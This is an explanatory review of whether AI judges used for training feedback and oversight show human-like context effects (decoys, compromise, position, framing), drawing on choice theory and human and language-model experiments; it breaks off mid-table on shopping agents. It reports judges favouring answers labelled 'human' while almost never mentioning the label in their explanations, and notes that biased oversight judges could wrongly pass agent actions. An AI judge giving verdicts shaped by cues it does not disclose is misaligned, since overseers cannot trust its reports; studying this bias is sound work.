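# Do AI judges inherit human context effects when giving feedback?

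## Context effects and how AI judges give feedback

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks answers, or decides whether a text or an action meets a criterion. Developers use AI judges to produce feedback for training other models and to check how those models behave, because human judges are slower and more expensive. Since the 1960s, psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have shown that a person's choice between two options can shift with the other options available, the order of the options and the phrasing of the question. A context effect is a shift like these, in which the judgment changes because of the item's surroundings while the item stays the same.

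For one item in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had a panel of AI judges compare two answers to a request for two rhymes for "Moon". One answer was "Soon, Loon" and the other was "Clone, June, Nore, Tune". The panel saw the answers in both orders, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A judge that considers only the rhymes would pick the same answer both times. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran this kind of check on four small open-weight models, using 100 pairs of answers. Showing a pair again in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers reversed 19 verdicts for the most consistent model and 47 for the least consistent.

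Adding a third option can also change a judge's choice. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text. Jev labeled bank customers' questions by what the customer wanted, first with only the correct label and its strongest rival as options, then with a third label added. The top choice changed for 5 to 6% of the questions when the extra label was an ordinary one, and for 15% when it was a paraphrase of the wrong label. Some of these changes are noise, since Jev's probabilities vary between calls, and some of the 15% may be cases where Jev chose the paraphrase itself. But every kind of extra label shifted the odds between the two original labels by more than the noise, even a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability.

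AI judges differ greatly in how often they change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared language-model judges from 2024 and 2026 and found that the newer ones rarely do. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in its panel, still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts.

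### Five effects in numbers

Suppose a judge rates answers on accuracy and clarity, each out of ten. Answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, answer B scores 4 and 8, and a judge that sees only these two picks each half the time. (All figures in this example are invented.)

Option D scores 7 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, so it is worse than A on both but better than B on accuracy. D is a decoy, an option that the judge rarely picks but that changes its choice between the others. If adding D raises A's share from 50% to 56%, the judge shows the *attraction effect*. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports this pattern for two language models acting as recruiters.

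The *compromise effect* comes from adding an extreme option instead. Suppose E scores 10 and 2, so that A lies between B and E on both scales. The judge now picks A 48% of the time, B 38% and E 14%, so the odds of A over B have moved from even to about five to four.

In the *similarity effect*, adding a near-copy of A, such as a paraphrase that also scores 8 and 4, reduces A's share more than B's. A and its copy end up with 26% each, and B keeps 48%.

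A *position effect* comes from changing the order of the answers while the menu, the set of answers the judge sees together, stays the same. For example, A wins 58% of the time when it appears first and 44% when it appears second. A *framing effect* comes from a change of wording that leaves the question or the facts logically the same. A note that 8 of A's 10 claims are correct carries the same information as a note that 2 of them are wrong. If A wins 54% of the time with the first note and 46% with the second, the wording caused the difference.

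*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added a line to each answer saying who had written it. Both judges favoured answers labelled "human" over those labelled "language model", and either of these over answers from an unknown author. They almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. This is a context effect, because the answers stayed word for word the same, but it is not framing in the strict sense, because the label adds a claim about the facts, true or false.

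AI judges also tend to favor long answers and their own writing, but these are not context effects because they concern the answer itself. Padding an answer changes its text, and a judge that favors padding may do so regardless of the answer's position or the answer it is compared with. Lukassen and colleagues tested for both kinds of effect. Some of their tests rewrite a response, for instance by lengthening it, while others leave both responses unchanged and vary their order or the text around them.

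Researchers often measure context effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by that of the other, so that zero means even odds. A's 58% from first place is a log-odds of +0.32 and its 44% from second place is −0.24, which puts the effect of the swap at 0.56. Ba and colleagues split a judge's log-odds for one answer over another into parts:

log-odds = a × q + b + δ + κ + noise

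Here q is the panel's shared preference on this item, a is how strongly one judge follows it, and b is that judge's standing lean towards the answer listed first in the original order. Swapping the answers or rewording the instruction shifts the whole panel by δ and this judge by an additional κ. For a judge without position or framing effects, δ and κ add up to zero.

### Independence and regularity

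Choice theory has a rule against effects of the menu, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Take any two menus S and T that both contain A and B. The rule demands that

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T)

where P(A | S) is the probability of choosing A from menu S. The odds of A against B may not depend on what else is there. In the form that R. Duncan Luce gave the rule in 1959, each option has a fixed positive strength v, and its probability is its own strength divided by the sum of the strengths on the menu.

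*Regularity* is weaker. It says only that adding an option C cannot raise another option's probability:

P(A | S with C added) ≤ P(A | S)

Independence implies regularity because, under Luce's formula, adding C shrinks the choice probability of every old option by the same factor. Regularity does not imply independence, since those probabilities can all shrink by different factors.

The attraction effect in the example breaks both regularity and independence, because A's share rose from 50% to 56%. The similarity effect breaks only independence, because no option's share rose but the odds of A against B fell from even to roughly one to two. The compromise effect usually shows up as a change in odds, as it does in the example, and it breaks regularity only if the middle option's own share rises. Likewise, an attraction experiment that reports only the target's share against its rival, leaving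 out the decoy's share, does not by itself show that regularity was broken. Position and framing effects fall outside both rules, which ignore the order and wording of the options. They break a simpler requirement, that the same set of options should get the same verdict. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, use the term "symmetry" for the part of this requirement that concerns order.

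The economist Gérard Debreu criticised independence in 1960 with an example about two recordings of one piece of music, which later authors retold with buses. A traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus. When a blue bus that differs only in colour is added, Luce's formula gives each option a third, so the car's share falls from a half. Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to split the rest. Luce's formula leaves the car's log-odds against either single bus unchanged and lowers its log-odds against the two buses together by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the buses fully substitute for each other, the car's log-odds against the two together stay unchanged and its log-odds against either one rise by 0.69.

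Violating independence is not always a mistake, because it would be odd to follow the rule when two options really are the same. The violation becomes a problem for feedback when a later step treats the judge's odds between two answers as if they depended only on those two answers.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that averaging across prompts can also produce an apparent breach of Luce's rule. Suppose that on one prompt model A and its near-copy each have strength 9 and model B has strength 1, while on another A and its near-copy each have strength 1 and B has strength 9. When the choice is only between A and B, A wins 90% of the time on the first prompt and 10% on the second, an average of 50%. With the near-copy added, Luce's formula gives A an average of 28% and B an average of 44%. The pooled odds of A against B fall from 1 to 0.65, although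 the odds on each prompt are unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues gave four AI judges menus of three answers and found a similarity effect of 0.10 in log-odds when they pooled the prompts. Within prompts, the average effect was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, although the effect was 0.12 for two of the judges.

A model of choice can represent context effects by letting an option's score depend on the menu. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives option j on menu S a score u_j(S) and sets its probability of being chosen to exp(u_j(S)) divided by the sum of exp(u_k(S)) over all options k on the menu. If the scores do not depend on S, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds. A decoy adds a positive term to the score of the option that dominates it, a near-copy adds a negative term to the score of the option it resembles, and two extremes together add a positive term to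 the score of the option between them.

Terms of this kind can reverse a choice. In an example from Pfannschmidt and colleagues, each item's score is a base value plus a bonus that depends on the other items on the menu. When the menu includes c, item a scores 1.1 and item b scores 0.8. When d replaces c, item a falls to 0.7 and item b rises to 0.9, so the winner changes from a to b even though neither c nor d comes close to winning.

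Language models seem to follow the independence axiom less well than other axioms of utility theory. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight and frontier models on six of these axioms, and independence was the weakest across the whole group.

### Three judging formats

Which effects can arise depends on what the judge sees in one call. In *single-answer scoring*, it sees one answer and gives it a score, say 7 out of 10. With no competing answers and no order, only framing can affect the score. However, judging options separately may reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues replaced Jev's list with a separate yes/no question for each option, adding options barely changed the scores, but the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

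In *pairwise comparison* the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. This makes position effects possible, but not attraction, compromise or similarity effects as defined above, because those need a third answer. The other answer in the pair can still affect which criteria the judge uses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next for the same question, and reports that the inconsistency shrinks when the judge writes one set of criteria per question and keeps to it.

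An AI judge's scores can conflict with its comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a conflict when the higher-scoring answer fails to win the comparison, or when two answers with equal scores produce a winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models both score and compare pairs of answers, 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, yet the models kept picking winners. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so that figure combines random variation with the effect of position.

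In *listwise ranking* the judge sees three or more answers at once and ranks or scores them. All five effects can arise here. To measure position effects in long lists, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) divides the list into regions such as head, middle and tail, and records how often one candidate outranks another for each combination of regions. The gap between the highest and lowest rates measures the instability. If X outranks Y 80% of the time when X is near the head and Y near the tail, and 45% of the time when they swap regions, the gap is at least 35 percentage points.

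| Effect | What changes | Independence | Regularity | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | A decoy joins the menu | Broken | Broken if the target's own share rises | Listwise |
| Compromise | An extreme option joins | Broken | Broken if the middle option's own share rises | Listwise |
| Similarity | A near-copy joins | Broken | Holds | Listwise |
| Position | The order | Does not apply | Does not apply | Pairwise, listwise |
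| Framing | The wording | Does not apply | Does not apply | All three |

### From a verdict to a trained model

With AI feedback, developers train a model on the judgments of another model, the AI judge, instead of or alongside human judgments. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. The judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a prompt with two candidate answers. It may write out its reasoning before it chooses. The developers then use the probabilities that the judge's next word is "1" or "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. To reduce position effects, Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

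The labels then train a *reward model*, which outputs one score r for an answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

This is Luce's formula for a menu of two, with strength v = e^r. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities are close to the labels. A label of 0.6 pulls the difference r(A) − r(B) towards 0.41. If the wording of the instruction had pushed the label to 0.7, the target would have been 0.85. The formula has no term for menu, order or wording, so any effect they have on a label enters the scores as if it were a difference in quality. In the last step, the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the error shrinks or grows during these steps depends on how regular it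 is.

Giving each answer a single score also means that some comparisons determine others. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time, because log-odds add. Bakshi and colleagues checked this on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. This suggests that closely related models are easier to tell apart than single scores allow. Two answers sampled from one model are even more closely related, but whether reward models show the same misfit is an open question.

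After training, a reward model typically scores each answer alone, so there is no answer order to swap in a test for position effects. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study for this reason. The labels used to train a reward model may still have come from pairwise comparisons with a strong position effect, and a swap test on the model can't rule this out.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. In the direct variant of Lee and colleagues, the judge rates each new answer on its own, from 1 to 10, during reinforcement learning. The method weights each possible rating by its probability, adds up the results and rescales the sum to serve as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), by contrast, keeps the pairs and trains the model directly on them, still using the Bradley–Terry formula. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based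 LLM Reasoning* that DPO relies on a fixed set of preference pairs, and name position bias among the weaknesses of AI feedback.

The other main use of AI judges is oversight, in which the judge checks what a model has written or done. For example, it may read the record of an agent's actions and decide whether any of them broke a rule. Such a judge often sees a single case, so framing is the main worry, but the set of options can also affect its judgment when it has to pick the most suspicious of several records. One distorted verdict in oversight can by itself decide whether an action goes ahead, whereas a distorted label in training is one among thousands.

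### What "inherit" can mean

The claim that AI judges inherit human context effects may mean only that their verdicts shift in the same direction as people's when the set of options, the order or the wording changes. Experiments can settle whether this happens by changing one thing at a time and repeating the unchanged prompt to measure noise.

Inheriting a context effect may also mean that the effect appears under the same conditions as in people and varies with the same causes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 language models to choose between a standard and a premium product, with a line of context that presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical errand. They tested a theory in which a buyer values a product at α_Q × quality − α_P × price, and thinking of the purchase as a treat raises the weight on quality relative to the weight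 on price. Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue, and the average model did so more than twice as often. But only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed the predicted change in sensitivity to both price and quality. The models' choices therefore shifted as people's do, but mostly without the reweighting that the theory gives as the reason. How much this tells us about the difference between models and people depends on whether the theory is right about people.

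"Inherit" may also mean that the effect came from human data, either text that people wrote or ratings they gave. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers a hint of such copying. ChatGPT and Qwen strongly favoured a safe option in the currency that people prefer, though less so as the choice became more costly. But finding the same effect in people and models does not show that it came from human data. A position effect might come from the way a network processes a sequence, and a similarity effect can come from averaging over prompts, as in the example with two prompts. An effect that appears under different conditions in models than in people could still have come from human data, since a model may learn a habit from human ratings and then apply it where no person would.

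## How large these effects are in people

Debreu's two recordings were a thought experiment. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested the idea in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) by having people choose among dot patterns, gambles and college applicants. Luce's formula fitted the choices among dot patterns, but with gambles and applicants, an added option drew more choices away from the option it resembled than the formula allows. Tversky proposed that people pick a feature they care about, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. If a traveller is equally likely to start with a feature that only the car has or one that only the buses share, they will take the car half the time, whether there is one bus or two.

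Tversky's model, like Luce's, implies regularity, meaning that adding an option to a menu can never raise the share of an option already on it. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted.

### Attraction and compromise

The contradiction came from Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for a camera and television sets, with two attributes for each option. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 is worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second. Across the six products, adding a decoy raised the target's share against its rival by 9.2 percentage points on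 average. (The target is the option that the decoy is meant to help.)

Hardly anyone chose the decoys, so the target's own share could rise too. The clearest evidence comes from 93 students who faced the same choices again two weeks later with the decoys removed. They picked the target 56% of the time with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to students repeating their first choices.

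Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points, while decoys that filled in the range of the target's stronger attribute added only 4. This is possibly because the gap between 50 and 70 looks smaller once a 40 is on the list. But a rating of 30 worked no better than a 40, so a longer range can't be the whole explanation.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect and then tested it on 372 students. In one problem, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. They also saw a third battery that was out of stock. When the third was a 10-hour battery with no risk, the 12-hour battery was the middle option and got 66% of the choices. When the third was a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, the 12-hour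 battery got 40%. Across five products, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option than when it was an extreme one, and the difference was significant in nine of 11 cases.

Simonson also replicated the attraction effect. A $1.90 beer took 31% of the choices against a better beer at $2.80. Its share rose to 43% with a decoy worse than the $1.90 beer and fell to 19% with a decoy worse than the $2.80 one. The attraction effect was 17 points larger among the half of the students who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for reasons, while the compromise effect hardly changed. Simonson suggests that people look for reasons they can defend, and that "this one is plainly better than that one" is a reason that doesn't depend on taste. Developers often tell AI judges to explain their verdicts, so the students who expected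 to justify themselves may be the closer comparison.

### Wording and order

In the standard framing experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), participants read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and otherwise all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment on 36 samples of participants in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found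 the effect again at about half its original size.

The classic example of a position effect comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. From left to right, the pairs took 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Similarly, the AI judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* almost never mentioned the author labels that had shifted their verdicts.

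The table gives four of these results in log-odds. Each row compares two opposite contexts, so the shift from a neutral context to either one would be roughly half as large.

| Effect | Experiment | Contexts compared | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Simonson, beer | A decoy worse than the cheaper beer, or one worse than the dearer beer | 1.15 |
| Compromise | Simonson, batteries | An unavailable 10-hour battery, or an unavailable 16-hour one | 1.07 |
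| Framing | Tversky and Kahneman, disease | Lives saved, or deaths | 2.21 |
| Position | Nisbett and Wilson, stockings | The same pair at the far right, or at the far left | 2.41 |

These are well-known demonstrations, and typical effects are probably smaller. In the 1982 experiment, decoys raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. For a target that starts at 50%, that is a shift of about 0.37 in log-odds, or roughly 0.75 between a decoy that favors the target and one that favors its competitor.

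### Where the attraction effect fails

Most attraction experiments describe every option with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that the effect depends on this numerical format. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or recognise at least one attribute of options such as fruit, jelly beans, film titles and photographs of hotel rooms. None produced an attraction effect. When people tasted Kool-Aid, a fruit drink, adding a half-strength grape version lowered the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%. Adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water lowered the share who chose the other spring water from 70% to 52%.

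Such studies differ from the older ones in many ways besides the missing numbers, so a better test is to keep the options the same and change only how people see them. In one experiment with 507 people, the choice was between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with a 23% chance of $507 as the decoy. When the chances were printed as numbers, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances, the share rose from 24% to 26%. In a second set of gambles, the decoy raised the corresponding share from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

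Frederick and colleagues also repeated an older experiment in which each option had a numerical rating and a verbal description. The attraction effect appeared when people saw both, and disappeared when they saw only the description. This is perhaps the most relevant published result on decoys for AI feedback.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got a reliable effect in 11 of them. Chance would give about five at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect was present, but the studies were large enough to have found many more. Here too, pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

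Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect occurs only under certain conditions, which the failed studies had not met. People must not already strongly prefer one of the original options, they must notice that the decoy is worse, they must weigh the attributes in similar ways, and they must not find the decoy either repellent or appealing. Duck Fart Spring Water arguably fails the last condition. But the reply does not easily explain the result with the wheels, because people rarely chose the decoy in that format either, which suggests that they saw it was worse. Nor does it explain a later experiment by Trendl and colleagues (2021) with films as the options. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) reports that this experiment met all the conditions and still found an effect of precisely zero.

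The effect sometimes persists when options are shown as pictures. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence of attraction in two of three experiments that showed options as points in a scatterplot. In *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli*, Brendl and colleagues (2023) propose that the effect depends on whether a visual attribute shows a quantity or a quality. That fits the scatterplots, but the shaded wheels also show a quantity and produced no effect.

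### Reversals and clear dominance

Sometimes a decoy helps the rival instead, as Spektor and colleagues found in 2018 when people had to pick the largest of three rectangles arranged in a triangle. Rath and colleagues think the decoys in such experiments were not really decoys. Suppose the target is 10 wide and 5 high, its rival is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If people compare widths and heights separately, the decoy is never better than the target but is wider than the rival. If they compare areas, which are 50, 50 and 40, the decoy is worse than both by the same amount, so it gives the target no advantage over the rival.

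Rath and colleagues formalise this as a count of wins. Each option is compared once with every other option, and the one with the most wins is chosen. The target and its rival tie with each other. If the target beats the decoy and the rival only ties with the decoy, the target finishes one win ahead. If both beat the decoy, the target and rival have the same number of wins.

To test the idea, Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes and asked which one needed the least sand to fill it out into a square. When the shapes were shown two at a time, people picked the correct one more often if the decoy was paired with the target than if it was paired with the rival. The gap was 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. As predicted, the stars produced an attraction effect in sets of three, even when arranged in a triangle. Rectangles arranged in a triangle produced no overall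 effect. The idea therefore explains a missing attraction effect better than a reversed one, since the new experiment with rectangles did not reproduce Spektor's reversal.

### What to expect when people judge prose

Written answers don't come with numeric scores for accuracy and clarity. In the invented example from the first section, a reader who judges accuracy and clarity separately will see that the decoy D is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. A reader who forms an overall impression will see two equally good answers and a worse one, like the person comparing areas. Most people probably read more like the second reader, so they may show little attraction effect when they judge written answers.

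This changes what counts as human-like. An AI judge that shows a strong attraction effect with a table of prices and ratings is behaving as people do. If the effect is equally strong with written answers, the judge may well be more susceptible than people are. If it shows no effect with written answers, that is weak evidence that it differs from people.

A scoring sheet with a number for each criterion would make the task more like a choice between beers, but it is unclear whether that would bring the effect back. In another experiment by Frederick and colleagues, half of the participants wrote down their estimates of the chances on the wheels before choosing, and the decoy still had no effect.

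The compromise effect could still occur in prose for attributes that readers can see at a glance, such as length, where a medium answer is visibly between a short one and a long one. Framing and position effects depend less on numerical tables, because the disease problem is a short piece of prose and the stockings had no numbers attached.

### People who rate AI output

Developers who train models on human preferences usually assume that how they word the question to raters matters little. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this with a simple game. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned the rules, watched pairs of short paths and picked one from each pair. A rater might prefer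 the path that collected more points, or the path with better decisions, even if those decisions had not yet earned points.

One group of people answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had only nine people. The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the path with more points, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a second version of the game, with an element of chance and ten people per group, neither of these two questions significantly moved choices in the direction the researchers intended, though one moved them significantly in another direction.

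This is not strictly a framing effect, because the three questions are about different things, and a careful rater could answer them differently without being inconsistent. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer, because it changed only how the facts were presented. Raters saw a number for each path, either its points or how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. They could have worked this number out from the rules, and nobody told them to use it. Their choices still moved significantly towards whichever number they saw, with about 40 people in each group. Both experiments are indirect evidence about feedback on written answers, since the raters were judging paths on a map.

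*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on position effects from more than 60,000 ratings of AI work by people with experience in the relevant jobs. Each person scored five models' answers to a work task from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. Some groups of raters saw the answers in random order and others did not, and Mertens and colleagues report that the lack of randomisation does not meaningfully change their results. This is reassuring about averages over thousands of tasks, but less so about single verdicts, because a rater could favour the first or last answer without much effect on how success rates vary with the length of a task.

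There appears to be no direct evidence on attraction and compromise effects among such raters. Human votes in Chatbot Arena cannot provide it, because voters compare only two answers at a time. A suitable experiment would show one group of raters two answers of similar quality and another group the same two plus a third, either a slightly worse version of one of them or a more extreme answer. Researchers would also need to check, using separate pairwise comparisons, that raters find the worse version clearly worse than the answer it was made from but not clearly worse than the other.

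## Choice experiments with language models as shoppers and recruiters

Since 2023, researchers have given language models the choice tasks that psychologists once gave to students, usually casting the model as a shopper or a recruiter. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), for instance, used products with a price and a quality rating to study how instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, affects its response to decoys.

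The decoy experiments follow the 1982 design of Huber, Payne and Puto. In the control condition, the model chooses between a target and its rival. The treatment condition adds a decoy. Each option is a point on a grid whose axes are two attributes. Models often favour an option because of its place in the list or its letter label, so careful researchers run all six orders of the three options and average the results.

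### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), Kremena Valkanova and Pencho Yordanov told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, to act as a fair and experienced recruiter and hire one candidate for each of six jobs. For the nursing job, the prompt listed two equally important qualifications, experience in clinical decision-making and in patient care. The target candidate had 3 years of the first and 6 of the second, the rival had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5.

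The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Valkanova and Yordanov read GPT-3.5's probability for each letter directly. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they sampled 100 answers for each order of the options, or 600 per menu. They compared the target's share of all choices with and without the decoy, so any real increase with the decoy violates regularity.

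The target's share rose in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five of the six for GPT-4, though the average rise was larger for GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, which required a degree and years of experience with design software. The target had a PhD and 3 years, the rival a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy a master's degree and 2 years. When the decoy also had a PhD, GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often.

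Valkanova and Yordanov placed the third candidate at every point on the grid, which gives stronger evidence than trying new decoys until one works. When the third candidate was clearly worse than only one of the other two, whether the target or the rival, it helped that one. Candidates worse than both made little difference, as in experiments with people. Candidates better than the target or the rival had no work permit, so the recruiter could not hire them, much like the out-of-stock batteries in Simonson's experiment. These candidates also tended to help the one they outdid, but less consistently.

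The best position for a decoy depended on the type of attribute. When the attribute was years of experience, decoys worked best if they were worse than the target on both attributes. When it was a degree, they worked best if they had the same degree as the target, which may be why the first decoy for the engineer failed. GPT-4 responded to decoys over a wider area of the grid than GPT-3.5, and the size of its response varied more.

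The same maps show a compromise effect, which is clearer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Adding a candidate with 1 and 8 years made the target, with 3 and 6, the middle option, and the target's share of choices rose. The target's share fell markedly when the added candidate was the most balanced of the three. That fall is less informative, because a strong new candidate takes choices from the others even without a context effect.

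Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the candidates' gender by changing "their" to "his" or "her". For GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's share only when the two had the same gender. Although gender is irrelevant to the job, a shared pronoun may make two candidates easier to compare. People, too, respond to a decoy only if they notice that it is worse than the target. For GPT-4, matching the decoy's gender to the target's made no significant difference on average. The decoy's gender made no difference in three jobs, but in the other three the decoy worked better when it and the target both had the usual gender for the job.

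A warning about the decoy effect in the prompt did not significantly reduce the effect on average in either model. The warning named the effect, explained it with an example, and advised the recruiter to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any who were worse than another on every qualification. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for some jobs, such as house cleaner, and slightly increased it for others. Varying the recruiter's role across four descriptions also made no significant difference. But the tests covered only six jobs and used a 1% significance threshold, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

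GPT-4's choices were unstable in a way the averages don't show. With the options in a fixed order, its probability of choosing the target was often close to 0% or 100%. In one order of the nurses, adding the decoy raised that probability from almost 0% to almost 100%. One such reversal raises the average over six orders by nearly 17 percentage points, so a large average effect can come from very few orders.

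Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV. An outdated CV in a database might also act as a decoy by accident. Sets of AI answers could contain accidental decoys too, since one of several drafts from the same model may be a weaker version of another.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. They found all four, although the pattern of effects differed somewhat from that in people. A decoy helps the target in attraction but helps its rival in repulsion, so if a model shows both, the direction of the effect must depend on the details of the menu. An experiment with one decoy in one position therefore can't establish whether a model is prone to attraction in general.

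The models also responded to context when Xie and colleagues asked for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, which are closer to what a judge writes than a single-letter answer is. But their one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the effects are as large as in people.

### New products and a human comparison

Valkanova and Yordanov compared their models with published results on people. Peng, Gui and colleagues gave people and models the same task in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). The team built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality and preferences. Then 501 people and their twins each made three purchases, from a menu of two products, a menu with a decoy and a menu with an added extreme option. The products were printers, televisions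 and phone plans, and the team wrote new descriptions that could not have been in the twins' training data.

| Effect on choosing the target | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.54 |

These figures are coefficients on the log-odds of choosing the target. Peng and colleagues coded the menu with the added option as +1 and the menu without it as −1, so adding the option shifts the log-odds by roughly twice the coefficient. For people, the attraction effect is therefore about 0.4, close to the 0.37 from the 1982 experiment.

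The twins did not reproduce the attraction effect, but this does not show that they are immune to it. Overall, they chose the target much more often than people did, by 2.84 in log-odds. If people had chosen it half the time, a gap of that size would put the twins at about 94%, which a decoy could raise only slightly. Huber, Payne and Puto expect no effect in people with such a strong preference either.

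The negative result for compromise is also hard to interpret. The analysis measured the target's share of all choices, which purchases of any third product can lower. The twins may have sometimes bought the extreme product without any change in the odds between the other two. For the same reason, the flat result for people does not rule out a shift in those odds. People who took longer to choose did show a compromise effect.

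### Agents that shop

Other experiments use agents, which are language models that operate software on a user's behalf. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents running on 17 models open two product pages in a web shop and put one product in the cart. Across more than 80,000 trials, the researchers varied which page the agent saw first and whether the products had the same rating and price. They also added nudges to one page, such as a line calling the product a best seller. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs, but only with the products' original ratings and prices.

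The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a product's chance of being chosen, for four of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Seen first, original pairs | Seen first, equal rating and price | Nudge, original pairs | Nudge, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −39.5 | +30.7 | +62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
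| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
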